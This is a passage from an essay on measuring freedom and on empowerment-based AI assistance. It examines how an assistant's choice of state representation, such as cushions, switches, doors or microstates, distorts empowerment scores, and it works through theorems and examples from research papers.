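The economist Robert Sugden objects that any such measure is "biased against individuality and originality." If nobody yet sees the point of a way of life, it adds nothing to the score until someone tries it and likes it. Yet one reason to want people to be free is that some of them will discover things nobody else would have thought worth doing.

### Carter's defense of counting

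In *A Measure of Freedom* (1999), Ian Carter agrees that some options are worth much more than others, but denies that their worth determines how much freedom a person has. Garnett explains the point with two bags of apples. One bag may hold better apples without holding more of them.

Carter's argument begins with a challenge from the philosopher Will Kymlicka. If religious freedom adds to overall freedom only because religion is important, then that importance already gives us a reason to protect it, and the claim that it increases overall freedom adds nothing. Kymlicka concludes that we can do without the idea of overall freedom. Carter concludes instead that we should measure it without reference to the worth of particular options, because freedom is valuable even when we can't say what it will be used for. A newly released prisoner can be overjoyed without having any plans. People want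 options because their goals may change or turn out to be mistaken, just as they want money before they know what they will buy.

Carter then has to explain how to count actions without ranking them. This is difficult because one movement can be described in many ways. A driver who puts her arm out of the window has extended her arm, let in some rain and signaled a turn. If each description were a separate action, she could perform indefinitely many at once and the count would be meaningless. Carter follows the philosopher Donald Davidson in treating them all as descriptions of one action, the movement of her arm.

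This creates a new difficulty, because movements differ greatly in their effects. If you can start an avalanche by clapping your hands, clapping gives you more freedom than it gives someone on a beach. So Carter weights each movement by how much space and time it and its foreseeable effects take up. To keep the number of movements finite, he divides space and time into a grid of small units. When two movements would have the same effects, such as firing the same shot with either hand, he counts the shared effects only once.

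A person's freedom is then the share of all her possible actions that nobody prevents:

$$\frac{F}{F+U},$$

where $F$ is the weighted number of actions she is free to perform and $U$ is the weighted number that other people prevent. Carter takes this formula from the philosopher Hillel Steiner. Cote shows that the reasons given for it support other formulas equally well, such as $F - U$. The choice matters. Someone with 8 free actions and 2 prevented ones scores 0.8, which beats the 0.75 of someone with 30 and 10. With $F - U$, the second person wins by 20 to 6.

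The method gives Carter's supporters a good answer to Taylor. Carter counts *combinations* of actions that a person can perform in sequence. If the police imprison anyone who worships, an Albanian may be able to pray in public, but she can't pray in public and then spend the next ten years out of prison. The ban removes all the combinations that begin with a prayer and continue with an ordinary life, while a red light removes only those that involve crossing one junction during one minute. Albania can therefore count as less free without anyone ranking religion above driving.

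However, the answer depends on the prison sentence, not on the religion. If the state locked the churches and otherwise left believers alone, the ban might restrict people over less space and time than the traffic lights do. Taylor would still consider the ban the more serious loss of freedom.

### Whether physical size can replace similarity

Carter hopes that physical size will also account for variety. Twenty-one brands of washing powder don't give a shopper three times the freedom of seven, because they all produce much the same clean clothes and he counts those effects only once. Red and blue cars would likewise overlap more with each other than with a train. If this worked in general, nobody would need to supply a similarity relation.

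Cote gives two examples in which Carter's measure fails. In a town full of pizzerias, each restaurant occupies a different place, so eating at one hardly overlaps with eating at another. Eating at a Thai restaurant and eating at a Korean one next door may overlap much more, yet those two restaurants offer more variety than two pizzerias at opposite ends of town. In the second example, a person at a computer can watch a film, play chess or grade essays while sitting in the same chair and making nearly the same movements. By Carter's measure, these very different activities are almost the same.

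The philosopher Matthew Kramer noticed that counting combinations also brings back the double counting in the washing powder example, because washing clothes with one brand and washing them with another belong to different combinations. Carter accepted the criticism and said he would like to blame his formula.

Sugden's objection is more basic. Carter measures how much a person can change the world in physical terms, and Sugden asks why the point of view of physics should take priority over that of a biologist or an artist. Carter replies that a measure can be neutral between people's values even if we adopt it for value-based reasons. He recommends physical size because he thinks it serves autonomy and progress, but the measure itself doesn't rank churchgoing above football. Garnett thinks this reply is broadly right, because our reasons for wanting people to have options can tell us which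 measure of options to use.

The reply shows that a measure can avoid ranking one person's pursuits above another's. But even on this reply, values determine which differences the measure records. A person who cares about the difference between a chess game and a film gains little from a measure that favors neither if it barely registers that she has a choice between them.

Garnett would combine the worth of a person's options, their variety, and a plain count. One of his examples in support of variety is a state that permits only one kind of marriage but lets couples choose among many typefaces for the certificate. By a plain count, couples there have many options. He still keeps the count as a partial safeguard, because whoever judges variety may miss differences that matter to other people. The count's weight should depend on how much we distrust our own categories, and he expects philosophical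 debate to settle that.

### Values in the questions people ask

All these proposals concern how an observer should divide up someone else's options. The philosopher Sara Aronowitz (2024) argues in *Locating Values in the Space of Possibilities* that people's values lie partly in how they divide up their own options.

Aronowitz's main example is Masha, who grew up in a religious Jewish household and later became an atheist. Masha now rejects the rule against mixing meat and dairy, but when she plans lunch, she still asks herself, "should I have meat or dairy?" Someone else might ask whether to have something spicy. Masha's question still affects what she eats. Aronowitz concludes that Masha is ambivalent and still partly holds her old values.

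The argument uses reinforcement learning, a theory of how people, animals and machines learn to act from rewards. An agent of this kind plans with a *state space*, a simplified division of the world into situations and actions. One might think that all of the agent's values lie in its rewards and that the state space is only a tool for obtaining them. That is true of some artificial agents. Suppose an engineer builds three robots for a hedge maze. The one that trims hedges needs to represent their height, the one that finds the exit needs a floor plan, and the one that clears the paths needs the weight of each obstacle. The engineer can choose a state space $c$ for each robot by maximizing

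$$\mathrm{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - C(c),$$

where VOR is the value of the representation, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well the robot does with the best plan it can make using $c$, and $C(c)$ is the cost of computing with it. The rewards come first and the state space follows from them.

According to Aronowitz, people divide the world into states guided by language, culture and personal history, not only by their current goals. In one experiment, French and German speakers watched videos and pressed a key whenever a new event began. French speakers were more likely to press it when someone changed direction, which matches how French uses verbs of motion. Such habits are stored in long-term memory, and rebuilding them every time our goals changed would be slow and risky. So a person's state space can carry information about values that we couldn't infer from what she currently finds rewarding.

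In another example, Hamza wants to protect birds and is buying windows. He compares single-pane with double-pane windows and chooses double, which are slightly safer for birds. He knows that a visible coating matters far more, but he doesn't think to divide his options into coated and uncoated windows. On the simple view, Hamza cares fully about birds and has made a planning mistake. Aronowitz argues that if he regularly overlooks the differences that matter to birds, he is ambivalent about them. He could resolve the ambivalence by changing how he divides his options or by caring less about birds.

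The first half of the argument is strong. Masha and Hamza would act differently if they asked different questions, even with the same beliefs and rewards. It is less clear that the questions themselves are values. French speakers presumably don't *value* changes of direction, and Hamza might just be annoyed when someone reminds him about coatings, which would suggest that he had made an ordinary mistake. Aronowitz describes a third man, Zaid, who picks up his brother's habit of considering birds when planning and thereby gains some reason to start caring about them, but Aronowitz is unsure whether this verdict is intuitive.

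Aronowitz restricts the claim to agents with limited time and memory. In the philosopher Richard Jeffrey's decision theory, an action's desirability stays the same however finely or coarsely one divides the possibilities. An ideal agent following this theory would choose the same lunch whether it asked about dairy or about spice.

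## Can any list of states be neutral between goals?

Jeffrey's ideal agent can divide its options as finely as it likes because it already knows how much it values each one. If it splits lunch into a meat lunch and a dairy lunch, it splits the probability too and averages the two values, so the value of lunch stays the same. An assistant that counts states has no values to average and counts every state once, so splitting a state raises the total.

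Supporters of counting can reply that counting each state once is fair to a person whose goals nobody knows. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, which introduced ESR, makes this reply precise with a theorem connecting a person's empowerment to her expected reward. One of the theorem's assumptions depends directly on the list of states.

### A guarantee about the average

Suppose a person attaches a reward to each state and tends to choose actions that bring her more of it. A number $\beta$ measures how strongly she favors the better actions. Nobody knows her rewards, so let $J$ be what she would collect on average, over all the rewards she might have. This average could stand for uncertainty about one person, or for a population of people who want different things. If the assistant looks far enough ahead, then

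$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \;\le\; \frac{\beta}{e}\, J,$$

where $\mathcal{E}$ is her effective empowerment in nats and $e \approx 2.718$. High empowerment therefore guarantees a reasonably high average reward. Low empowerment guarantees nothing either way.

The proof has two steps. First, in the very long run, her present action is connected to where she ends up only through her rewards, because she keeps steering toward the same things. So her action can't carry more information about the distant future than it carries about her rewards. Second, her action carries little information about her rewards unless some actions yield more reward than others, and this limits the information to $(\beta J/e)^2$.

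One of the theorem's two assumptions is ergodicity, which means that, for some behavior of the person and the assistant, every state has a positive probability of occurring later. Death and other irreversible events violate this assumption, which limits how far the theorem applies to real life, but the problem would arise with almost any list.

Skill coverage is the assumption that matters here. Shift and rescale the person's rewards so that they become weights $w_1, \dots, w_n$, one for each state, which are never negative and add up to 1. The assumption is that all such sets of weights are equally likely:

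$$(w_1, \dots, w_n) \sim \text{Dirichlet}(1, \dots, 1).$$

This is a prior, a set of beliefs about what the person wants before anyone has observed her. It has one weight for each state on the list, so whoever chooses which states to list also helps determine the prior.

### Eight arrangements of cushions

A list might have three outcomes: the person is at home, at work or in the hospital. Each has an expected weight of 1/3. If a designer replaces "home" with eight states, one for each arrangement of the sofa cushions, the list has ten states, each with an expected weight of 1/10. The home states together then have an expected weight of 8/10.

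She is now presumed to care which arrangement of cushions she gets, but not to like being at home more. When she is at home, the cushions are in one arrangement and she gets only that arrangement's weight, which on average is the same as the weight of work or the hospital. Under the uniform prior, the probability that she values any two arrangements exactly equally is zero, and there is an 80% chance that what she wants most on the list is a particular arrangement of cushions.

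The assumption can change what help seems best. Suppose an assistant can either put the cushions within her reach, so that she can have any arrangement but stays at home, or arrange transport, so that she can go to work, go to the hospital or stay at home with the cushions as they are. If she always picks the best state open to her, and $m$ of the $n$ states are open, her expected weight is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(1 + \frac12 + \dots + \frac1m\right).$$

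| List | Cushions within reach | Transport | Better for the average person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 states | 0.33 | 0.61 | Transport |
| 10 states | 0.27 | 0.18 | Cushions |

The theorem holds for both lists, but the averages cover different hypothetical people. With the longer list, those people care mostly about cushions.

The same paper gives a more realistic case in its discussion of safety. A family with a child can go to fewer places on vacation, and nobody wants an assistant that discourages people from having children for that reason. If the list contained fifty vacation destinations and one entry for having a child, the uniform prior would put 98% of the expected weight on the destinations.

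According to the paper's appendix, the argument also works for other priors if one adds a correction term favoring states that people are more likely to want. That could deal with the cushions, but someone would have to supply information about what people are likely to want, and the method's main attraction was that it didn't need this information.

A designer can bring the expected weight of home back to 1/3 by giving each of its eight arrangements a parameter of 1/8 in the Dirichlet distribution and leaving work and the hospital at 1. But to do this, the designer has to know that the eight states belong together. The smaller parameters also make the person's presumed tastes more extreme, because most of home's weight now tends to fall on one or two arrangements. To express the belief that she doesn't care about cushions, the designer has to merge the states again.

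### Splitting a goal

Counting goals has the same problem. In Heitzig and Potham's power metric, a person whose only goal is to be at home, and who is sure to attain it, has $\log_2 1 = 0$ bits of power. If we replace that goal with $k$ variants, each of which she is sure to attain if she wants it, she has $\log_2 k$ bits. For example, if the variants are being at home with the cushions in each of eight arrangements, she has 3 bits, although nothing in her life has changed.

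Splitting can also lower the score. Suppose she is at work, which is one of her listed goals, and is sure to get home if she tries. Ignoring delay, she has $\log_2(1 + 1) = 1$ bit. If the family splits home into eight arrangements and she can choose among them, her power rises to $\log_2 9 \approx 3.17$ bits. But if someone else arranges the cushions at random, she attains any given arrangement with probability 1/8. With $\zeta = 2$ her power is then

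$$\log_2\!\left(1 + 8 \times \tfrac{1}{64}\right) \approx 0.17 \text{ bits}.$$

She can get home as reliably as before, but her calculated empowerment has lost most of its value. That result is right for someone who cares where the cushions are. For anyone else, it gives the assistant a reason to take cushions into account even though they don't matter to the person it is helping.

If we try to avoid choosing goals by counting every non-empty set of states as a goal, a trivial difference between states counts exactly as much as a grave one. Take four states: at home with the cushions on the left, at home with the cushions on the right, in the hospital, and dead. They form 15 non-empty sets. A set separates two states if it contains exactly one of them. For the two cushion arrangements, there are two ways to choose which one to include and four ways to include or exclude the other two states,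 so $2 \times 4 = 8$ sets separate them. By the same calculation, 8 sets separate being at home with the cushions on the left from being dead.

In simple cases, an assistant that counts the goals in this family would rank a person's situations just as it would by counting the states she can reach. If she can choose with certainty among $m$ of the $n$ states, she can attain every set that contains at least one of them, which makes $2^n - 2^{n-m}$ goals. With four states, that is 8, 12, 14 or 15 goals, depending on whether she can reach one, two, three or four of them. For a given list of states, the number of goals depends only on $m$ and increases with it.

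### Why the description has to matter

Halpern and Koller, in *Representation Dependence in Probabilistic Inference*, investigate whether any rule for assigning probabilities could give the same conclusions however one describes a situation. They start with maximum entropy, a rule that spreads probability as evenly as the known facts allow. If you know nothing about an object and describe it only as colorful or not colorful, the rule gives a probability of 1/2 that it is colorful. Suppose you instead describe it by whether it is red, whether it is blue and whether it is green, and call it colorful if at least one answer is yes. Seven of the eight combinations of answers make it colorful, so the probability becomes 7/8.

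Two descriptions can both look natural and still give different probabilities. Suppose you learn only that half of all birds fly. Maximum entropy gives a probability of 1/2 that an object is a bird if your basic terms are "bird" and "flies," but 2/3 if they are "bird" and "flying bird."

Halpern and Koller prove that other rules share this problem with maximum entropy. If a rule gives the same answers under every redescription and has only plain facts to work with, the most it can conclude about anything those facts leave open is that its probability lies between 0 and 1.

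Their argument adapts easily to the cushions. Suppose the rule assigns a probability $\alpha$, above 0 and below 1, to the person most wanting to be at home. The rule uses no information about her wishes, so relabeling the possibilities shouldn't matter, and it must also assign $\alpha$ to "home with the cushions on the left" and $\alpha$ to "home with the cushions on the right." These exclude each other and together make up "home," so home must have probability $2\alpha$ as well as $\alpha$, which is impossible unless $\alpha$ is 0.

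So a prior over goals that didn't depend on the description would be too vague to help an assistant choose between cushions and transport. Halpern and Koller think their results support the view that a choice of representation carries information, including the designer's bias. One list of states might still carry the right information, and four kinds of list are serious candidates.

### Physical microstates

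A microstate is a complete physical description, down to the position and motion of every particle. The case for using microstates is that they leave nothing out. Whatever a person wants from her physical surroundings, there is some set of microstates in which she gets it, and the designer doesn't have to decide whether to include cushions or tiles. The designer must still decide how finely to divide continuous quantities, but physicists at least have a standard way of measuring volumes in the space of positions and momenta.

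The difficulty is that there are so many microstates. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that human goals are few and coarse by comparison. Picking out one goal from a thousand takes less than 10 bits, however many particles there are, but the upper limit on a person's empowerment keeps growing with the number of steps she can take.

A uniform prior over microstates also implies that a person cares more about dust than about where she is. Suppose each of the three places comes in a million versions that differ only in their dust. Two versions of home will typically differ in value by about as much as an average version is worth. But a person who goes home gets whatever dust happens to be there, so what matters to her is the average value of the million versions, and this average will typically differ between home and the hospital by only about 0.1%. The difference shrinks further as the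 list becomes finer, so a list of every microstate is complete but far from neutral.

### What the person can perceive

Defining states by what the person can sense leaves out most of the dust, because she can't see it. This is also reasonable in principle, since she seems unlikely to want one outcome over another if she could never tell them apart. And a designer who models her senses correctly isn't imposing a view of what matters, because the senses are hers.

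Researchers have often counted only some of an agent's perceptions as outcomes. In *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014), the agent uses all its sensors to work out its current situation, but only its final location counts as an outcome. Someone other than the agent therefore chose which perceptions count.

A list of states that covered everything a person perceives would still leave out some of her most serious goals. A woman may want her savings to go to the town library after she dies. She will never perceive whether they do, so if states are defined by what she senses, a will that her executor honors and one that he ignores lead to the same state. People also want their friends to be sincere when they aren't there to check.

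Halpern and Koller raise another objection to using sensors. Two agents with different sensors can both talk about the distance to a tree before either has observed anything. It would be odd if they held different beliefs about that distance, and odder still if swapping sensors made them swap beliefs. The same applies to beliefs about what a person wants. When she puts on her glasses, she can see the pattern on each cushion, so a list of states based on perception gets longer. The glasses give her new abilities, but they are not evidence that she has begun to care about cushions.

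### What the person can control

An assistant meant to increase someone's power could count only the differences that person can make. This excludes the weather and the flicker of a screen, and Bastankhah and colleagues show that a network can learn to ignore such things without anyone listing them. A defender of this approach could add that the library's money counts, because the woman controls it through her will.

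But people can control many things that don't affect their goals. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues describe a case where a person has one of four goals and three steps in which to act. A robot can let her use either a board of seven switches that affect none of the goals, or the controls that attain them. Each distinct course of events counts as an outcome. She can flip one switch or none at each step, which gives 8 possibilities per step and $3\log_2 8 = 9$ bits of empowerment. With the controls, she can attain any one of the four goals at any of the three steps, or do nothing, which gives 13 possibilities and about 3.7 bits.

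A robot maximizing her empowerment gives her the switches, which leaves her no chance of attaining any goal. With the controls, she would be certain to attain her goal. Adding switches or steps can make the gap as large as one likes. She could use the switches to send a message, but telling an observer which of four goals she has takes only 2 bits, so most of the 9 bits would still be useless to her.

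The robot in this example also decides what she can control, so a list of the differences she can control changes with the robot's help and can't be an independent standard for judging that help. To count disabling the goal controls as a loss, someone has to include the goals on the list whether or not she can currently attain them.

### The distinctions of ordinary language

Over many generations, people have had reason to name the differences that affected their lives, so a language is a rough record of what they have found worth distinguishing. It has words for home, work and hospital, but no separate word for each arrangement of dust. It also covers things that nobody perceives directly, such as whether a will was honored, and things that a particular person can't control. This makes Heitzig and Potham's suggestion of taking goals from language models attractive.

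Ellis and colleagues likewise use a language model, instead of a list, to choose which decisions are worth leaving to a programmer. They describe the resulting actions as broadly useful and helpful "for the most people." This aim is reasonable, but a list built to suit most people is not neutral toward everyone else.

Language doesn't provide a fixed list either. English can describe "home with the cushions on the left" and any other arrangement of the cushions. A designer therefore needs a rule for which phrases count, such as how often people use them. But frequency measures what people talk about, which is only loosely connected to what they want. For example, a paint catalog may name forty shades of white, and a mosaic designer may have no words for the pattern she wants.

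Ordinary language seems to me the best of these candidates because it already reflects many human values. For that reason, though, it can't be neutral between the people whose concerns shaped it and those whose concerns didn't.

### Neutral between which goals?

Halpern and Koller propose settling for partial neutrality. A designer specifies which changes of description should make no difference and builds a rule whose conclusions stay the same under those changes. For example, the designer might allow "colorful" to become "red, blue or green," but not "red" to become "sparrow."

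The designer has to make the probabilities in two descriptions match only at the start, because the standard rule for learning from new facts keeps them matched. Suppose the short list gives each place a probability of 1/3 of being what the person wants most, and the long list gives each of the eight arrangements of cushions at home 1/24, so that home still has 1/3 in total. If the assistant then learns that the answer isn't work, home rises to 1/2 on both lists. If all ten states on the long list had started at 1/10, home would have risen from 8/10 to 8/9 on that list, and the two lists would still have disagreed.

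This suggests that designers could test an assistant by splitting the states on its list in ways they believe nobody cares about and checking whether its choices change. A list of places with suitable weights could then be usefully neutral between people who want to be at home, at work or in the hospital. The test would catch an assistant that neglects transport because it has started to count cushions. But the designers must first decide that cushions don't matter, and if they decided the same about tiles, an assistant that threw away the mosaic designer's pattern would pass.

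## How far does counting states mislead an assistant?

Splitting a state shows whether an assistant's choices depend on its list of states, but not how much the person loses when that list is poor. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues come closer to measuring this loss in their November 2026 paper. They score the same situation by a person's empowerment and by her capability to attain each goal in a family, and prove how much the two scores can differ. They connect the scores through a quantity they call goal revelation.

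### What an onlooker could learn

Suppose a person has one of $N$ goals. An onlooker knows how she would pursue each of them and starts out thinking all $N$ equally likely. The onlooker then watches the state of the world for $T$ steps, without seeing her actions. Goal revelation is the number of bits the onlooker learns about her goal, on average:

$$I(G;\xi \mid s) = H(G \mid s) - H(G \mid \xi, s),$$

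where $G$ is her goal and $\xi$ is the sequence of states. With four goals, it can't exceed 2 bits. It may be lower because different goals lead her to do the same thing, as when she needs her coat both for the shops and for the park. It may also be lower because different actions have the same result, for instance when her controls don't work.

The main theorem puts the quantities in order:

$$B(s) \;\le\; I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\le\; I(A \to \xi \mid s) \;\le\; \mathcal{E}(s).$$

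The left side, $B(s)$, is a lower bound that increases with the person's power, as Heitzig and Potham define it. The right side is her empowerment, which here counts whole courses of events and lets her react to what she sees. The *directed information* from her actions to the states lies between revelation and empowerment. It is the sum, over all steps, of the information her actions so far give about the next state, given the states before it.

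Empowerment is the maximum directed information that any way of behaving could produce. Her actual behavior is one of those ways, so the directed information it produces can't exceed her empowerment.

Next, her goal can affect the world only through her actions, so the states can't reveal more about her goal than her actions put into them. This step uses directed information because ordinary mutual information would also count her reactions to what she sees. For example, if she rings a bell whenever the weather is what she hoped for, the bell and the weather are related, even though she has no influence on the weather.

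For the floor, let the onlooker guess whichever goal came true. If she attains her goal with probability $p$ on average, the guess is right at least that often. A standard result called Fano's inequality turns a rate of right guesses into a minimum number of bits. Write $e = 1 - p$ for the rate of failure and $h(e)$ for the entropy of an event with probability $e$. As long as $p$ is at least $1/N$,

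$$I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\ge\; \log_2 N - h(e) - e\log_2(N-1).$$

With four goals, each of which she attains 90% of the time, revelation is at least 1.37 bits out of a possible 2. This assumes that no course of events attains two goals at once.

The theorem gives counting some support, because a low score always limits how reliably a person can attain such goals. If an assistant leaves her with only 1 bit of empowerment, her average success rate across four of them can't exceed about 81%. A high score doesn't guarantee that she can attain them, because none of the inequalities holds in reverse.

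### Switches and rooms

The clearest failure is the earlier case of the seven useless switches, where a robot can make either the switches or the controls a person needs for her goal respond to her, but not both. The controls are doors from a hall to four rooms, and her goal is to be in a particular room.

| What the robot enables | Empowerment over 3 steps | Goal revelation | Chance that she attains her goal |
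|---|---|---|---|
| The seven switches | 9 bits | 0 bits | 0% |
| The doors to the four rooms | 3.70 bits | 2 bits | 100% |

Over $T$ steps, $m$ switches score $T\log_2(m+1)$. The doors to $N$ rooms score only $\log_2(NT+1)$, because the person can either stay in the hall or choose which room to enter and when, and she stays in the room she enters.

The switches' score therefore grows in proportion to the number of steps, while the doors' score grows only with the logarithm of that number. Over ten steps, the switches score 30 bits and the doors 5.4. Over a hundred, they score 300 and 8.6. Even a single switch scores higher than all four rooms once she has five steps, with 5 bits to their 4.4.

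Part of this gap comes from counting whole sequences of events. If only the final state counted, she could reach 64 arrangements of the switches (6 bits) or five places (2.3 bits) in three steps. With more time, the switches' score would rise to a maximum of 7 bits. But the robot would still choose the switches, and adding more switches could still make the gap arbitrarily large.

The example also depends on the robot having to choose between the doors and the switches. If it could leave both working, doing so would give her the most empowerment, and she would get to her room. Useless options do harm when they compete with useful ones for the assistant's time, space, or the person's attention. The theorem shows that the gap between the two scores has no upper limit, but not how often such conflicts arise in a home or an office.

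Recording only her location would give the switches 0 bits and solve the problem, but that remedy isn't always available. *Uncertainty about value naturally leads to empowerment* (2023), a short paper written for a research hackathon, describes a puzzle in which a helper can push a box into a large room or a corridor. A person could then move the box to any of eight spots in the large room, or to only two or three in the corridor, one of which is where she wants it. Counting states favors the large room, which gives 3 bits to the corridor's 1.6 at most. The spots she doesn't want are also box positions, like the one she does want, so there is no irrelevant variable to drop.

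Goal revelation would also be a poor target. Suppose a person has two buttons that each do the right thing 90% of the time, and both fail in the same way the rest of the time. If someone swaps their wires and she keeps pressing them as before, an onlooker still learns 0.9 bits about her goal, but her chance of attaining it falls from 90% to zero.

### Differences too small to matter

Useless options can also be places that are almost the same. Ji and colleagues prove in *The Geometry of Empowerment* that an agent can have arbitrarily high empowerment within an arbitrarily small region. They give the agent $K$ skills, each of which takes it to a different point within a distance $\epsilon$ of some center. The agent's empowerment is $\gamma\log_2 K$ bits, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If the value of a place changes by at most one unit per meter, the best and worst skills differ in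 value by at most $2\gamma\epsilon$.

A person who can put down a cup in any of 1,024 places inside a circle of radius one centimeter has 9 bits of empowerment when $\gamma = 0.9$, as many as with the seven switches. But the best place is at most 0.018 units better than the worst.

The same paper also proves a result in favor of counting. Suppose the world has finitely many states and the person's rewards for them are independent and, once suitably scaled, equally uncertain. Then the average value of being able to pick the best of her skills is at least about half her effective empowerment in nats. This guarantee shrinks if some differences between states are less likely to matter to her than others. It drops to zero if there is even one difference she is certain not to care about, and almost any realistic list of states contains one. She may still benefit from empowerment then, but the theorem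 no longer guarantees it.

### Random worlds

These constructions are designed to make counting fail. To test counting without such a design, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments of 50 states each. In each state, a person could choose among eight actions, each leading to five possible outcomes with random probabilities. Every outcome was a possible goal, so none was useless to control. She acted once, choosing the action most likely to produce the outcome she wanted.

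The states had an average of 0.585 bits of empowerment and 0.497 bits of goal revelation. Both were low because the outcomes were noisy. Of the 2.32 bits of initial uncertainty about her goal, the onlooker could not resolve 1.69 because of noise and another 0.14 because two or more goals sometimes called for the same action.

In 57.8% of the environments, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation. Picking one of the 50 states at random would match only 2% of the time, so the paper's comparison to a coin flip understates the agreement. The two rankings had a Kendall's tau correlation of 0.751, which means that they put about 88% of pairs of states in the same order.

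The comparison with capability matters more for the person, but empowerment matches capability less closely. Because $B(s)$ rises with her power, it ranks the states exactly as her power does. Its correlation with empowerment was 0.581, so the two agreed on about 79% of pairs of states. The correlation between empowerment and revelation also depended on size, falling from 0.863 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.700 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

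An assistant that counted outcomes in these worlds would usually do a decent job but would fairly often miss the best option. As the paper points out, the setup favors agreement between counting outcomes and choosing well, because it leaves out useless controls and crossed wires. A real kitchen has plenty of useless things to control. But it also has structure that random numbers lack. Opening a door gives a person access to both lunch and a great deal of dust, so an assistant that counts the dust may still open the door. Nobody knows which of these effects is stronger in ordinary settings.

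Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do suggest something that one could measure there. Let $p$ be how often people attain the goal they are pursuing, and let $q$ be the share of all listed goals that an average course of events happens to satisfy. Then, with $h$ defined as before and even if goals overlap,

$$I(G;\xi \mid s) \;\ge\; p\log_2\frac{1}{q} + (1-p)\log_2\frac{1}{1-q} - h(p).$$

If a list has ten goals, people attain theirs 80% of the time, and an average course of events satisfies two of them, then $q = 0.2$ and revelation is at least 1.2 bits. A company could calculate this bound from its records if it knew what each person had been trying to do.

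The number is also above zero when people miss their goals *more* often than chance would predict, so it needs careful interpretation. The researchers recommend using it to monitor a system but not as a reward, because rewarding a system on its own measurement would corrupt the measurement. Like every other quantity in the paper, it depends on the list of goals, and the researchers did not consider goals outside that list.

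### A loss that leaves the score unchanged

In the switch and cup examples, the assistant counts too many states. It can also count too few, and then a person may lose something important while her score stays the same.

Suppose a woman who uses a wheelchair lives with relatives in a house with four rooms. Each room has a door that she can leave open or close. An assistant records only which room she is in. It is considering whether to remove all the doors.

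| What the assistant records | With doors | Without doors | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her room, and whether its door is closed | 3 bits | 2 bits | −1 bit |
| Her room only | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0 bits |

With the doors in place, she can bring about eight situations. In the notation used earlier, her 3 bits split into 2 that the record keeps and 1 that it discards:

$$I(A;S' \mid s) = I(A;f(S') \mid s) + I(A;S' \mid f(S'),s) = 2 + 1.$$

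Removing the doors would mean she could never be alone again, but the assistant is indifferent because the record leaves out the bit that this destroys. If removing the doors also let her get onto the balcony, her score would rise to $\log_2 5 \approx 2.32$ bits and the assistant would remove them. With the fuller record, the same change would lower her score from 3 bits to 2.32.

A better estimator wouldn't help, because the assistant has calculated its score correctly. Counting goals wouldn't help either, since no set of recorded states corresponds to "alone in the bedroom." The same problem occurs in the grid with a pushable box that Klyubin and colleagues used. Removing the box would reduce the agent's empowerment by up to 1.86 bits, but the loss wouldn't appear if only the agent's position were recorded.

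A missing variable does less damage if it affects something the assistant records, as the immovable box does by blocking the agent's way. The woman's assistant would have a reason to keep the doors if losing them eventually cut her off from a room, perhaps because a relative took it over. But the assistant would have to plan far enough ahead to predict this, and it would still be protecting her access to the room instead of her privacy.

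The score can also leave out people other than the user. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) found that an assistant maximizing one simulated user's empowerment reduced a bystander's in 27% to 96% of generated grid worlds, depending on the setup.

The two errors also differ in how easily someone would notice them. A person who gets seven switches instead of a working door can see that something is wrong, and so can anyone who inspects what the assistant is counting. With the missing doors, she can see the problem, but it doesn't appear in the assistant's records.

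### Changing the description and keeping the objective

Researchers can test how much the representation matters in practice by holding the objective fixed and changing only what counts as a state, but few have done so. The simplest example is the grid with a box. The most ambitious is in *Scaling Empowered Agents*, where Ji and colleagues trained a simulated ant that went to the center of its arena or to the ball, depending on which variables counted as part of the state.

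That experiment shows a large change in behavior, but it doesn't show how much control one ant loses by using the other's list. The researchers judged one version by its distance from the center and the other by its distance from the ball. To find the loss, they would also have to measure how well the ant at the center can control the ball. The experiment also involves only the ant's own empowerment, with no person to assist.

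An older study made a similar comparison for a related problem. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, wanted to stop an agent from damaging things that its reward didn't mention. They gave it an extra reward function that had nothing to do with its task, and penalized any action that changed how much of this extra reward it could go on to collect:

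$$R(s,a) - \lambda\,\big|Q(s,a) - Q(s,\varnothing)\big|.$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the task, $Q$ is how much extra reward the agent could collect after an action, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. The method was proposed in the hope that an agent that preserved its ability to pursue an arbitrary goal would also leave the world fit for goals that nobody had written down. It limits an agent's side effects and doesn't measure anyone's empowerment, so it applies to assistance only by analogy.

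The test used SafeLife, a game with patterns of living cells that grow and die by fixed rules. The agent earned points for building gray patterns or removing red ones. It earned nothing for green patterns, and the researchers measured side effects by how much the agent disturbed those green patterns.

The extra reward was a single number, which the researchers computed from the screen in two ways. In one version, they used 100,000 images from random play to train a network to compress each image into one number. In the other, they shrank the image and took a randomly weighted sum of its pixels. The table compares the side effects with those of the same learning method without a penalty.

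| Task | Learned code | Random weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns | 28% | About the same as another learning method without a penalty |
| Build patterns, with more green cells | 63% | Slightly more than with the learned code |
| Build patterns, with new cells appearing at random | 39% | 52% |
| Remove red cells | About 75% | About 100% |

The learned code did better on every task, so the encoding appears to have mattered, but $\lambda$ also differed. According to the paper's list of settings, it rose from 0.001 to 0.1 with the learned code and stayed at 0.001 with the random sum. Because the two extra rewards may differ in scale, it is hard to tell how much of the gap the difference in $\lambda$ explains.

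Turner and colleagues also varied the length of the learned code, testing codes of 1, 4, 16 and 64 numbers. Longer codes allow a more detailed description, but they mostly led to more side effects, perhaps because the resulting extra rewards were harder to learn.

The researchers were most surprised that a single number, which nobody had chosen for its meaning, protected the green patterns at all. They suspect that wrecking a pattern makes many goals harder to reach, so almost any one of those goals can serve as a warning. Where that is true, a crude representation may do little harm. It isn't true of the woman's doors, because taking them down makes every recorded goal as easy to reach as before, or easier.

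Nobody appears to have made this kind of comparison with human users. *AvE*'s user study compared copilots with and without the bonus, and Ellis and colleagues compared their coding assistant with a baseline but kept the program text as the state throughout. The Lunar Lander game would suit such a test well. People could fly with two copilots that were identical except that one's bonus counted only the craft's position, while the other's also counted its tilt and speed. Researchers could then compare how often people landed with each copilot and how much control they felt they had.

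## Is choosing a representation easier than learning what a person wants?

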